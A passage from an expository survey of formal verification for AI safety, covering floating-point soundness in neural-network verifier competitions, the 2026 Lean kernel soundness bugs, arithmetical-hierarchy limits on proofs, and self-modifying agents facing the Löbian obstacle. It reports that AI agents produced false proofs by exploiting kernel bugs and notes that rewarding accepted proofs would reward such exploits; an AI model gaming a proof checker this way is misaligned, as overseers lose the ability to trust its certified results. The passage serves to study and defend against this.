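The two columns for 2025 come from the same answers. The organisers had found that one input could violate a claim on one machine and satisfy it on another, so they also scored the answers with a tolerance, counting violations that missed by at most $10^{-6}$. This changed the ranking on an image benchmark with 200 claims. Without the tolerance, NNV came first with 190 proofs, although α,β-CROWN had received credit for violations of 29 of the same claims. With it, the organisers rejected 19 of NNV's proofs and NNV came last. NNV's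 methods include a statistical one with only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the false proofs.

Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, hides violations where the usual search methods are unlikely to find them. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, whose team designed the benchmark, received credit for finding violations of all 50 claims. But when scored without tolerance, NeuralSAT also received credit for proving 12 of these claims, and CORA for proving 18. Scoring with tolerance adds exactly 12 and 18 wrong answers to their totals, so these are probably the same cases.

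The count that allows a tolerance isn't necessarily more accurate. Ladner and colleagues point out that a tolerance changes the claim being checked, so a true claim may appear to be violated. Under the 2026 rule, a violation could refute another tool's proof only if it occurred without any tolerance in one fixed software environment. This makes the verdicts repeatable, but because that environment also rounds, it doesn't establish what the network would do in exact arithmetic.

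One benchmark, cersyve, directly concerns unlimited time. It has 12 claims about neural safety certificates, including claims about whether a system can ever leave the set that its certificate describes. CORA gave one wrong answer on this benchmark in 2025, and nnenum gave one in 2026.

### Remedies and what they cost

Jia and Rinard suggest *quantised* networks, which use whole numbers or other coarse values and can avoid floating-point arithmetic. Integer addition gives the same result in any order, as long as every sum fits in the memory reserved for it. But converting a trained network to integers produces a different network, which may be less accurate, and the proof has to be about the converted one. Giacobbe and colleagues met this requirement by converting their certificates for circuits before the final check.

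Developers who keep ordinary arithmetic can round bounds outward and allow for every order of addition, which makes the bounds looser. Or they can fix the environment in which the network runs. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds are practically sound if the network always adds in one known order and the verifier uses the same order, number format and rounding rules. Fixing the order loses some of the speed of parallel hardware, and the proof covers only that set-up, so a new processor, a library update or a different batch size may invalidate it.

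None of this protects against bugs in the verifier. To catch their effects, the verifier can output a proof, such as the lists of multipliers for ReLU networks, for a small independent program to check. Competition tools already have to support a reported violation with an input that anyone can run, but they can report that no violation exists without giving evidence. Ladner and colleagues name proofs for these reports of no violation as a long-term goal.

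With such proofs, who or what wrote the verifier would matter less. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, had no recorded wrong answers, and its team created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. A checked proof would be a better reason to trust its results than a good competition record.

The proofs take time to produce and can be very long. The checker may also have bugs, although a small program is easier to inspect. If the checker calculates with exact fractions, it confirms a theorem about the exact network, so the developer still needs one of the other remedies to deal with rounding.

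### Rounding errors over unlimited time

If the order of summation can vary, a safety claim has to hold for every input, every number of steps and every order. The claim stays at the Pi-1 level despite the extra "for all". But rare orders matter more when a system runs for longer. If a harmful order occurs once in a billion decisions and the system makes ten decisions per second, it will occur about once every three years.

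One such error can break an invariant. The water tank spills above level 8, and its controller adds 2 whenever the level is at most 6. Suppose the level is 6.0000001 and the controller rounds it to 6. It then adds 2, which raises the level to 8.0000001, and the tank spills. The proof that the level stays between 0 and 8 leaves no margin for this error, because adding 2 at level 6 brings the tank exactly to its limit.

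Lowering the controller's threshold to 5.9 creates a safety margin. If the measured level and the amount added are each wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, the level after filling is at most

$$5.9 + \varepsilon + 2 + \varepsilon,$$

which stays within the limit if $\varepsilon \le 0.05$. The errors don't build up, because the argument for each step starts from any level between 0 and 8, whatever errors came before. The margin only has to cover the error of a single step, even if the tank runs forever.

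The same reasoning works for a barrier certificate $B$, whose invariant is the set of states with $B \le 0$. Suppose an exact step from any state in this set leads to a state where $B \le -m$. If the actual step lands within $\varepsilon$ of the exact one, and $L$ is a Lipschitz constant for $B$, then $B$ is at most $-m + L\varepsilon$ after the actual step. The invariant therefore still holds if $L\varepsilon \le m$.

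This requires every step to end some distance inside the invariant. A system that only keeps a quantity constant has no such margin, and its errors can add up. If each step causes an error of $10^{-9}$ in the same direction, the errors use up a reserve of 0.1 after $10^8$ steps, or about four months at ten steps per second.

The braking car has this weakness, since full braking keeps $2Bp - u^2$ constant. One solution is to assume weaker brakes in the proof than the car has, so that the quantity grows while the car brakes and the gap is still closing. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, assuming 4.5 m/s² instead of 5 raises the required gap from 40 metres to about 44.

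The collision-avoidance networks also need a margin in their scores. They issue the advisory with the best score, so a tiny error can turn a climb into a descent, and a small margin in the aircraft's position can't make up for that. If rounding changes each score by at most $\eta$, the verifier can require that in every state of the invariant, some permitted advisory scores better than every forbidden one by more than $2\eta$. The running network will then never choose a forbidden advisory in those states. However, the verifier must reject a network if a permitted and a forbidden advisory are almost tied for the best score anywhere in the invariant, even if the exact network always chooses a permitted one.

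## Safety proofs in Lean and the kernel bugs of 2026

If a network verifier outputs proofs that a small program can check, users don't have to trust the verifier, but they do have to trust the small program and the theory it implements. Lean, a proof assistant and programming language, relies on such a program, called its kernel. In the summer of 2026, people found several ways to make the kernel accept proofs of false statements.

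### What the kernel does

People usually write Lean proofs with *tactics*, which are commands such as "use induction" or "solve this by arithmetic". Each tactic produces a piece of formal proof called a *proof term*. The *kernel* is the part of Lean that checks these terms, and it does nothing else. The Lean reference manual points out that a bug in a tactic doesn't threaten soundness, because the kernel still checks the term the tactic produces.

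In Lean's logic, every statement is a *type*, like "whole number" or "list" in a programming language, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. To check a proof, the kernel works out its type and compares it with the theorem. Two types can look different and still be equal after calculation, for instance if one has 2 + 2 where the other has 4, so the kernel also has to calculate.

The safety claim for the water tank looks like this in Lean:

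```
def step (x : Int) : Int := if x ≤ 6 then x + 2 else x - 3

def run : Nat → Int
  | 0 => 5
  | k + 1 => step (run k)

theorem stays_in_range : ∀ k, 0 ≤ run k ∧ run k ≤ 8
```

The first definition is the controller's rule, and the second gives the level after $k$ steps. A proof by induction would go after the last line, with one case for filling and one for draining. Its finite proof term would establish the theorem for unlimited time.

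If the kernel has no bugs, a proof it accepts shows that the theorem follows from Lean's rules and the axioms the proof uses. Anyone can add new axioms, so Kang and Kim require fixing the theory before choosing the statement to prove. Otherwise, someone could add the statement itself as an axiom.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) shows how one extra axiom can make a Lean proof untrustworthy. Lean users can settle some questions by running compiled code instead of having the kernel do the calculation. The result then enters the proof as an axiom, like Marabou's result in the dosing proof. For one function that extracts part of a string, the compiled code didn't match the logical definition. Given an extremely large position, the definition gave an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. Users could therefore prove in Lean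 that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and from this contradiction they could prove anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

Trail of Bits found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and Lean's developers fixed it within five days. The kernel had worked correctly. Anyone who asked Lean to list the axioms behind the theorem would have seen a fourth one next to the three standard ones.

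### Five ways to prove a falsehood

Bugs in the kernel itself are more serious because the list of axioms can look normal. Lean has a statement called *False*, from which every other statement follows. A proof of it would let someone certify any unsafe program as safe. Nobody reported a bug of this kind in the kernel of the previous major version, Lean 3, during its entire release history. In July and August 2026, Lean's developers fixed at least five in Lean 4. The table also shows how they affected *nanoda*, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in the language Rust:

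| Fix released | What was wrong | Who found it | Effect on nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Missing check for undefined variables | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported |
| 28 July | Unchecked arguments in some data types | Ramana Kumar, through an AI-assisted proof | Lacked this bug, but an older version accepted the false proof |
| 21 August | Stored results of equality tests | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | Rejected the false proofs |
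| 21 August | Faulty test for whether something is a proposition | Selsam, with internal models | Accepted the false proof |
| 21 August | Overflow in a memory counter | Selsam, with internal models | Not affected |

The Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.32.1 describe the first bug. The kernel checked ordinary definitions and theorems for undefined variables, but not *opaque* definitions, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs. To exploit this, a malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had cruder ways to get bad proofs accepted, so the developers did not regard the bug as a new danger. For proofs from people who may be dishonest, they recommend a tool named comparator, which the bug did not affect.

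The second bug did affect comparator. On 25 July, Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that the kernel builds auxiliary types when one data type occurs inside another. Some arguments were lost when it did this, so the kernel never checked them. A week-old version of nanoda did check them, but an unrelated bug made it wrongly accept an expression in the proof that the official kernel had skipped.

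The unrelated bug in Bailey's checker was fixed a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the earlier report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested that both bugs were discovered because models had become strong enough to find them.

The release notes for Lean 4.34.0 list the other three bugs, although the fixes first came out in 4.33.1. The equality bug is the most surprising, because it came from a shortcut that added only true results. The kernel's equality test never reports a false equality, but it misses some true ones. To save time, the kernel stored each equality it found, so after finding that $a=b$ and $b=c$, it could accept $a=c$ even if a direct test would have failed.

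The kernel's answer to a question therefore depended on which questions it had already processed. An attacker could make the kernel get different answers to the same question at two stages of constructing the induction rule for a data type. The rule's type then no longer matched how the kernel calculated with it, which led to a proof of False. The kernel now stores results only for the exact pairs it has tested.

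The proposition bug undermined a different rule, which forbids extracting data from a proof. The rule is necessary because Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as equal. Without it, someone could extract 0 from one proof and 1 from another proof of the same statement, which would make 0 equal 1. When the kernel could not determine whether it was handling a proof, it proceeded as if it were not and skipped this protection, when it should have rejected the input.

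The memory bug was in Lean's reference counting, not its logic. Lean counts the references to each object so that it can free the object's memory once no references remain. The counter had only 32 bits, so billions of references could overflow it and corrupt the object's state. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make Lean free an object still in use and exploit the resulting corruption to prove False.

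AI systems also exploited the bugs. According to the notes for Lean 4.33.1, an OpenAI agent produced two false proofs from the equality bug, and OpenAI's models generated the false proof from the proposition bug. All three August bugs require deliberately constructed input, so they pose little risk to people who check only their own proofs, but more to a gatekeeper that accepts programs and proofs from an AI agent. Training that rewards an agent for every accepted proof would also reward it for exploiting such a bug.

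### How far the defences have come

A small kernel is easier to inspect. Henrik Böving, in a discussion in the *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), said Lean's kernel was a couple of thousand lines of C++. But the kernel also depends on other software, including Lean's memory management and GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers. Lean now requires a newer version of GMP, because bugs in older versions could cause Lean to accept false results. The kernel also now checks the induction rules it generates, which it previously used unchecked. This check would catch the mismatch that the equality bug caused.

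Machine Logic's blog post about the Collatz episode, *Why is it all in the kernel?*, mentions soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

A second defence is to check each proof with several kernels. A Lean (2026) presentation from June argues that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that a single kernel would miss. The record from the following months is mixed. After the Collatz episode, de Moura could still say that getting a false proof past both kernels had taken two distinct bugs. That reassurance no longer held in August, when the proposition bug let the same false proof pass both the official kernel and nanoda.

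The Lean Kernel Arena tests checkers on proofs known to be valid or invalid. In November 2026 it listed 36 entries, in languages from C++ to COBOL. Fifteen, including the official kernel and nanoda, rejected all 97 invalid proofs. Nine accepted at least one, and the others declined some tests, crashed or ran out of time. A perfect score shows that a checker resists attacks that people have already thought of.

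A third defence is to prove the kernel correct. In *Lean4Lean* (2024), Carneiro describes lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, and proves parts of it correct. This work uncovered one soundness bug. But the verification was incomplete, and lean4lean later turned out to have the data-type bug behind the false Collatz disproof, because that part of its code was ported from the official kernel.

lean4lean also rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the Arena. However, it wrongly rejected seven of the 150 valid ones, including OpenAI's formalisation of a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. These are failures of completeness, which create extra work but don't certify anything false.

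A complete correctness proof would show that a kernel accepts only what Lean's theory allows, but it would leave open whether the theory itself proves falsehoods. All five bugs were software errors, and fixing them required no change to the theory.

### Why consistency is enough for "never"

How much one must assume about the theory depends on the claim. Suppose a theory $T$ proves that a program never opens a file:

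$$\forall x\,\forall s\;\neg\mathrm{Opens}(p,x,s).$$

Suppose also that this is false because the program opens the file on input 3 after 40 steps. $T$ can prove that it does, because the 40 steps are a finite calculation and $T$ contains enough arithmetic to check it. But $T$ also proves $\neg\mathrm{Opens}(p,3,40)$, which is one case of the general claim. $T$ proves both a statement and its negation, so it is inconsistent.

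The same argument works for any Pi-1 statement, because every false one has a counterexample that a finite calculation can confirm. So if $T$ is consistent, every Pi-1 statement it proves is true, even if some of $T$'s axioms are false.

### Why "eventually" needs more

A false response claim may have no such counterexample. Let $T'$ be Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", as in the discussion of circuits. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, so is $T'$, although its added axiom is false.

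Suppose a server searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic before it answers any request. $T'$ proves that the search always succeeds and hence that the server answers every request, but in fact the server never answers any.

$T'$ proves that the server will answer the first request, and for each particular number $n$ it also proves that the server has not answered it after $n$ steps. These statements cannot all be true, but no finite proof can derive a contradiction from them, because it can use only finitely many of them.

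Response claims therefore require the condition already given for circuits, *Sigma-1 soundness*, which means that every Sigma-1 statement the theory proves is true. This is enough because the theory also proves, for each particular request, that an answer comes at some step. Nothing weaker would be enough for all Pi-2 claims, because putting an unused "for every $n$" in front of any Sigma-1 statement turns it into a Pi-2 statement.

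| Claim that the theory proves | Level | What must be true of the theory |
|---|---|---|
| The program never opens the file | Pi-1 | It is consistent |
| It answers every request within ten steps | Pi-1 | It is consistent |
| It stops on input 0 | Sigma-1 | Its Sigma-1 theorems are true |
| It eventually answers every request | Pi-2 | Its Sigma-1 theorems are true |
| On input 0, it makes only finitely many errors | Sigma-2 | Its Sigma-2 theorems are true |

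A deadline therefore makes a response claim easier to trust as well as easier to test, because a developer who can prove a bound on the waiting time only needs the theory to be consistent. One can also confirm the Sigma-1 claim in the third row without trusting a proof, by running the program and waiting for it to stop.

### What a stronger theory adds

The gatekeeper's program $q$, which misbehaves if it finds a proof in $T$ of its own safety, also shows why no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

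Suppose $T$ proves its own consistency. $T$ is strong enough to carry out the argument about Pi-1 statements, so it also proves that every safety claim it proves is true. As before, $T$ then proves that $q$ is safe, and $q$ finds this proof and misbehaves. $T$ has therefore proved a false safety claim, which a consistent theory cannot do, so $T$ is inconsistent.

Löb's theorem extends this limit to what a theory can prove about the soundness of its own proofs. A stronger theory such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent and can certify the version of $q$ that searches proofs in Peano arithmetic.

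ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but this gives little reassurance to someone who doubts Peano arithmetic. ZFC proves every arithmetical statement that Peano arithmetic proves, and more, so if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, ZFC would be too. Relying on a stronger theory to prove more theorems therefore requires more trust.

The type of trust needed again depends on the claim. "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is a Pi-1 statement, since it says that no proof in Peano arithmetic leads to a contradiction. A ZFC proof of it is therefore reliable if ZFC is consistent. "Every Sigma-1 theorem of Peano arithmetic is true" is a Pi-2 statement, because it says that for every proof of a Sigma-1 sentence there is a witness to that sentence. Relying on ZFC's proof of this requires ZFC to be Sigma-1 sound.

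The same limit applies to Lean. Böving mentions a soundness argument for Lean 3's logic and a sketch of the small changes needed for Lean 4. If Lean's theory is consistent, any such argument has to assume something that the theory cannot prove. So trusting proofs checked by even a fully verified kernel would still require an assumption about the theory.

### Whether the theorem says what people meant

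A correct kernel and a sound theory guarantee that the formal statement is true, but not that it matches the ordinary-language claim it is meant to express. This became a practical issue when AI systems began translating whole papers into Lean.

OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time, and published a Lean version with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the Lean version does not confirm the written proof. They distinguish two tasks. In the first, people have already translated the theorem correctly, and an AI system only has to find any Lean proof of it. In the second, the system must translate every definition, lemma and argument of the written proof without changing its meaning. Success at the first task shows the theorem is true, but the written proof may still be wrong.

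They illustrate this with the claim that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. Their deliberately faulty proof factors the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, a product that is negative at $x=0$. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors instead, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have concluded that the original argument was correct.

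In OpenAI's proof, Lemma 8.6 has an estimate of the form

$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+4}}.$$

Here $N^{-1}F$ is a function calculated from the function $F$, and $\|\cdot\|_{C^r}$ is the largest absolute value of a function or any of its derivatives up to order $r$. The closest Lean theorem has $m+5$ instead of $m+4$, which makes it weaker because it requires a bound on one more derivative of $F$. The theorems differ because their proofs use different infinite series.

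Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. The mismatch matters to someone who wants to use the written lemma elsewhere. For a safety claim, differences in intermediate steps are usually harmless because the kernel checks the whole formal proof, but a mistake in the definitions or the final statement is more dangerous.

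This could easily happen with the tank if someone declared its level as a natural number instead of an integer. In Lean, subtracting 3 from the natural number 2 gives 0, because natural numbers cannot be negative. A controller that drains 3 units from a tank containing 2 would therefore appear to leave it at 0. Lean would accept a short proof that the level never falls below 0, and the same proof would work for every controller. The theorem would be true, but it wouldn't show whether a real tank runs dry.

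Bastounis and colleagues also argue that the general problem of resolving ambiguities in mathematical text lies above every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, so it is harder than the halting problem. People can still check a particular translation, just as they can prove that some particular programs halt. For the tank, they can compare a few lines of definitions with the actual controller. For a claim such as "this agent never causes harm", they must also judge whether the formal definition of harm covers what people mean by it.

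## Systems that rewrite themselves and must trust their successors

The proofs described so far concern programs that stay the same. If a system can replace its own code, a proof about the present version does not cover later ones. Designers could require the system to prove each change safe before making it. But if the new version follows the same rule, it will act on proofs that nobody has found yet, and the present system has to judge it without seeing them.

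### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a system that rewrites itself in *Gödel Machines*. The system's initial program contains axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and a *utility function*, which measures how well it is doing. Part of the program searches through possible proofs. As soon as it finds a proof that a rewrite is useful, the machine carries out that rewrite, which may change any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

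According to *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), the machine must also have proved that continuing to search for other rewrites is not useful. Any rewrite it makes is therefore globally optimal by its own utility function. Schmidhuber (2005) says this optimality is relative to Gödel's limits on what is provable. He does not think these limits should worry us, because "humans cannot do much either" if a rewrite's usefulness cannot be proved.

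### What the system has to prove

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) use a simpler design to show where the limits matter. Their agent has a *fallback policy*, which gives a default action, such as doing nothing, for every observation. An untrusted component may suggest a different action, with a proof in a theory $T$ that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the default action otherwise. Anyone who believes $T$'s theorems can conclude that the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy.

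Now suppose the suggested action is to install a successor with the same design and the same theory. The agent needs a proof in $T$ that the successor will also do at least as well as its fallback policy. The natural argument goes like this:

1. The successor departs from its fallback policy only if it has a proof in $T$ that the new action is good enough.
2. Whatever $T$ proves is true.
3. So the new action is good enough.

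$T$ can prove step 1 from the successor's code. For step 2, the agent can't check the successor's proof, which doesn't exist yet, so it needs a general statement. If $\Box P$ means "$T$ proves $P$", the agent needs a proof in $T$ of

$$\Box P \rightarrow P$$

for every statement $P$ of the form "this action is good enough". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, described why this fails and called the problem the *Löbian obstacle*. Their "tiling" agents approve the construction of very similar agents, so the design repeats like a pattern of tiles.

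### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if $T$ proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$, then $T$ proves $P$. In other words, $T$ can vouch for its own proofs of $P$ only if it already proves $P$. The theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem:

1. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$. Let $T^*$ be $T$ with the added axiom "$P$ is false".
2. $T^*$ proves that $T$ does not prove $P$, since otherwise $P$ would be true.
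3. If $T^*$ were inconsistent, $T$ would prove $P$ by contradiction. $T^*$ can prove this fact about itself, so together with step 2 it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, $T^*$ is therefore inconsistent. So $T$ proves $P$.

The agent needs $\Box P \rightarrow P$ for every action its successor might take, including disastrous ones. By Löb's theorem, $T$ would then have to prove that all these actions are at least as good as the successor's fallback policy. As Fallenstein and Soares put it, that would make the fallback policy the worst of all possible policies.

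Adding $\Box P \rightarrow P$ as an axiom for every $P$ doesn't solve the problem, because $\Box$ refers to proofs in the old theory $T$. An agent with the enlarged theory could trust a successor that used $T$, but not one that used the enlarged theory. Axioms that refer to proofs in the enlarged theory itself would make that theory inconsistent. When $P$ is "0 = 1", such an axiom amounts to "this theory is consistent", so the theory would prove its own consistency, which no consistent theory of this kind can do. With an ordinary theory such as ZFC, the argument stops at step 2, so the agent can't use it to justify even an obviously harmless rewrite.

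The obstacle is less severe when proof length is limited. For any particular $P$ and $k$, $T$ can prove "if $P$ has a proof of at most $k$ symbols, then $P$ is true" by checking every proof up to that length, though this takes time exponential in $k$. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists the related open problem of how much longer the shortest proof of $P$ can be than a given proof of $\Box P \rightarrow P$.

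To justify a rewrite, the Gödel machine must prove that rewriting is better than continuing with its present code. But it can't prove that its theory is consistent, so it can't rule out that its present code would find a contradiction. From a contradiction it could "prove" any policy useful, and it might happen to adopt the best one. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the machine can't prove any action strictly better than continuing with its present code.

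Schmidhuber's reply about humans is less convincing here. People who assume the theory is consistent can rule out this scenario, just as people who assume Panigrahy and Sharan's AI system is accurate can certify a program that the system cannot.

### The button that never gets pressed

Too much trust in future proofs is also dangerous. Suppose an agent wants a button to be pressed eventually. At each step it can press the button or wait. If it trusts its future proofs, it can reason that at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed anyway. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent decides to wait. It reasons the same way at every step, so it never presses the button.

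Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*. "The button will get pressed" is a Sigma-1 claim, so no amount of waiting refutes it. An agent that uses ZFC can't complete the argument for waiting and therefore presses the button. The Löbian obstacle thus protects the agent from the paradox, and any remedy for the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

### Giving each successor a different theory

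One remedy is to let the agent use a stronger theory than its successor. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, and let $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ with the added axiom "$T_n$ is consistent". If $T_n$ is consistent, then its Pi-1 theorems are true, and $T_{n+1}$ can prove this implication. So an agent that uses $T_7$ can trust the "never" claims that a successor proves in $T_6$.

Fallenstein and Soares describe a version with stronger axioms, in which $T_{n+1}$ contains $\Box P \rightarrow P$ for every statement $P$ that $T_n$ might prove. In both versions, an agent that starts with $T_7$ can justify only seven rewrites in this way. After that it has only ZFC and faces the same obstacle again.

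They consider another result by Fallenstein more promising. It shows that there is an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements, where each theory proves that the next one's Pi-1 theorems are true. An agent can therefore justify an unlimited series of rewrites, but only for Pi-1 claims, such as "at no time does the AI destroy the world".

Some claims about expected utility also fit this form. Let $u_t$ be the expected utility of a new action at step $t$ and $v_t$ that of the fallback, both between 0 and 1. Let the weights $\gamma_t$ have a finite total, so that later steps count for less. Then the new action is at least as good overall exactly when, for all $m$ and $n$,

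$$\sum_{t \le m} \gamma_t u_t + \sum_{t>m} \gamma_t \;\ge\; \sum_{t \le n} \gamma_t v_t.$$

The left side is what the new action yields up to step $m$ plus the most it could yield afterwards. If the utilities, the weights and their total are computable fractions, a program can check the inequality for any given $m$ and $n$, so the whole claim is Pi-1.

### Turing's progressions

In 1939 Alan Turing studied what happens if one keeps adding consistency axioms. After $T_0, T_1, T_2, \ldots$ comes $T_\omega$, which contains all their axioms, then $T_{\omega+1}$, which adds "$T_\omega$ is consistent", and so on. He proved that such progressions reach every true Pi-1 statement. This seems to give a proof of safety for every safe program, but whether it does depends on how one describes the theories.

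A theory with infinitely many axioms can refer to them only through a program that lists them. Take any Pi-1 statement $P$, of the form "every $w$ passes the check". Write a program $L$ that begins with the axioms of $T_0$ and then does the following for $n = 0, 1, 2$ and so on:

- If all numbers up to $n$ pass the check, $L$ lists "$T_n$ is consistent".
- If one of them fails, $L$ lists "the theory whose axioms $L$ lists is consistent".

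Let $U$ be the theory whose axioms $L$ lists. If $P$ is true, no number fails the check, so $U$ has exactly the axioms of $T_\omega$. Suppose we add the axiom "$U$ is consistent". If some number failed the check, $U$ would have its own consistency as an axiom and would therefore be inconsistent, contradicting the new axiom. So no number fails, and the enlarged theory proves $P$.

This proof gives no reason to believe $P$. If $P$ is false, $U$ is inconsistent and the new axiom is false. One must therefore already know that $P$ is true to know that $L$ lists the right theory. Choosing the right path through the progression is as hard as answering the original question. A system that adopted such a theory to certify its successor would in effect assume that the successor is safe.

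### Probabilities instead of proofs

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) follow up on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They study when an agent that maximises expected utility would want to modify itself.

Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its entire policy, an action for every possible observation, in a single calculation. They assume that utility depends only on outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is then an equally good policy that produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because such an agent does no real reasoning about its later decisions.

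They also prove a theorem for an agent that chooses its action for each observation separately. This theorem assumes that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good by itself. Demski and colleagues object that this comes close to assuming that the agent's decisions are good. The theorems also concern only whether an agent wants to change, and an unsafe agent may want to stay as it is.

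Probabilistic reasoning doesn't automatically avoid the procrastination paradox either. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system, by Paul Christiano and others, had almost the same problem. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes replacing exact self-verification with approximate trust in successors over a limited period.

### An unchanged checker

The Löbian obstacle arises because the agent must approve proofs that its successor will find later. A different design leaves that approval to a fixed checker, which alone can install new code. For each proposed version, the checker requires a complete proof in $T$ of the Pi-1 claim that, while the version runs, it never performs the forbidden action, alters the checker, or installs code without going through the checker.

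This claim covers a version's behaviour on every input for as long as it runs, but not the behaviour of its replacements. If $T$ is consistent, the claim is true of every version that passes. If the initial version also has such a proof, and every replacement must have one, then each version is safe until it is replaced, through any number of rewrites. This induction resembles the one for the car, where a property of a single decision was enough to cover unlimited time.

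All the versions can use the same theory, because the people who install the checker assume that $T$ is consistent and the system never has to prove it. The installers can also allow a new checker if $T$ proves that the new checker accepts only proofs the old one would accept. This is a claim about two programs, so $T$ doesn't have to prove that its own theorems are true. However, moving to a stronger theory would require people to trust that theory as well, and any bug in the checker remains until someone replaces it.

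*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a working example in which programs can change the interpreter that runs them. Each change needs a proof, checked by Lean's kernel, that it is a *conservative extension*, meaning that it adds new behaviour but preserves the old. One accepted change lets a number act as a function that multiplies, so `(2 3 4)` gives 24, while `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. The kernel rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no valid proof exists for it.

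The system can also change the rules for accepting modifications, but only if the change passes a check one level up. Amin leaves the theory of such repeated steps open.

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) uses a fixed checker for a narrower purpose. Its agent can rewrite code close to the part that scores its proofs, so the checker does not rely on the agent's reports of success. It uses a trusted copy of Lean to recheck each proof against the original task, and it rejects proofs with gaps. This protects the score but does not show that the agent's changes to itself are safe.

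### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and finite machines

Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can certify that a general, self-modifying AI system will remain safe. Part of his argument covers systems that don't change, and there he relies on Rice's theorem for unlimited inputs. Melo and colleagues had replied to such arguments that one can exhaustively check any finite machine that always halts. Gumbau Mezquita answers them with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

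Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can list exactly those sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite *structure*. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them. For example, the objects could be moments and memory cells, and the relations could record what each cell contains at each moment.

To see why, take any machine $M$ and write a sentence $\varphi_M$ that describes a complete record of $M$ running until it halts. Some finite structure satisfies $\varphi_M$ exactly when $M$ halts, so "not $\varphi_M$" is true in every finite structure exactly when $M$ never halts. A program that listed every sentence true in all finite structures would therefore confirm non-halting for every machine that never halts, which is impossible.

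Gumbau Mezquita accepts that safety is decidable for any one finite configuration of hardware. But no algorithm can decide whether a given safety claim is true for all finite configurations. He considers a guarantee covering all of them necessary because self-modification might produce any configuration next.

A checker that examines each new configuration before it runs needs a proof only for that configuration. A claim about all finite configurations may also be provable, since it is a Pi-1 statement and particular Pi-1 statements often have proofs. For instance, a proof that a program never opens a file may work for any amount of memory.

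Gumbau Mezquita adds that checking even a single configuration may take too much computation. He claims that some cases have no sub-exponential procedure if P ≠ PSPACE, but this assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures.

### Does safety survive the next change?

Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a program $\Phi$ that always halts and turns each version's code into the next version's. He assumes that if two versions behave identically, their successors do too. He also assumes that the silent program is unsafe and has an unsafe successor, and that at least one safe program has an unsafe successor. Under these assumptions, he proves that no algorithm can decide for every program whether $\Phi$ preserves that program's status as safe or unsafe.

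The proof uses a program that simulates a machine $M$ and, if $M$ halts, behaves like the safe program whose successor is unsafe. If $M$ never halts, the program is silent, so it is unsafe both before and after the change. If $M$ halts, the program goes from safe to unsafe. Deciding whether the program's safety status stays the same would therefore solve the halting problem.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can decide whether a system will be safe after its next change, even if we know that it is safe now. This doesn't follow, because the program in his proof is safe only if $M$ halts, and in that case its successor is always unsafe. Knowing that the program is safe therefore tells us that its successor is not. In his example, a program is safe if it answers every input, but $\Phi$ produces successors that answer at most one.

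The conclusion does hold for some other kinds of change. Suppose that safety means never opening a certain file, and that each successor behaves like the old version except that it opens the file whenever the old version would print 1. A program that simulates $M$ and prints 1 if $M$ halts is safe whatever $M$ does, but its successor is safe only if $M$ never halts. So no algorithm can decide, for every safe program, whether this change preserves its safety.

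### Changing only with a proof

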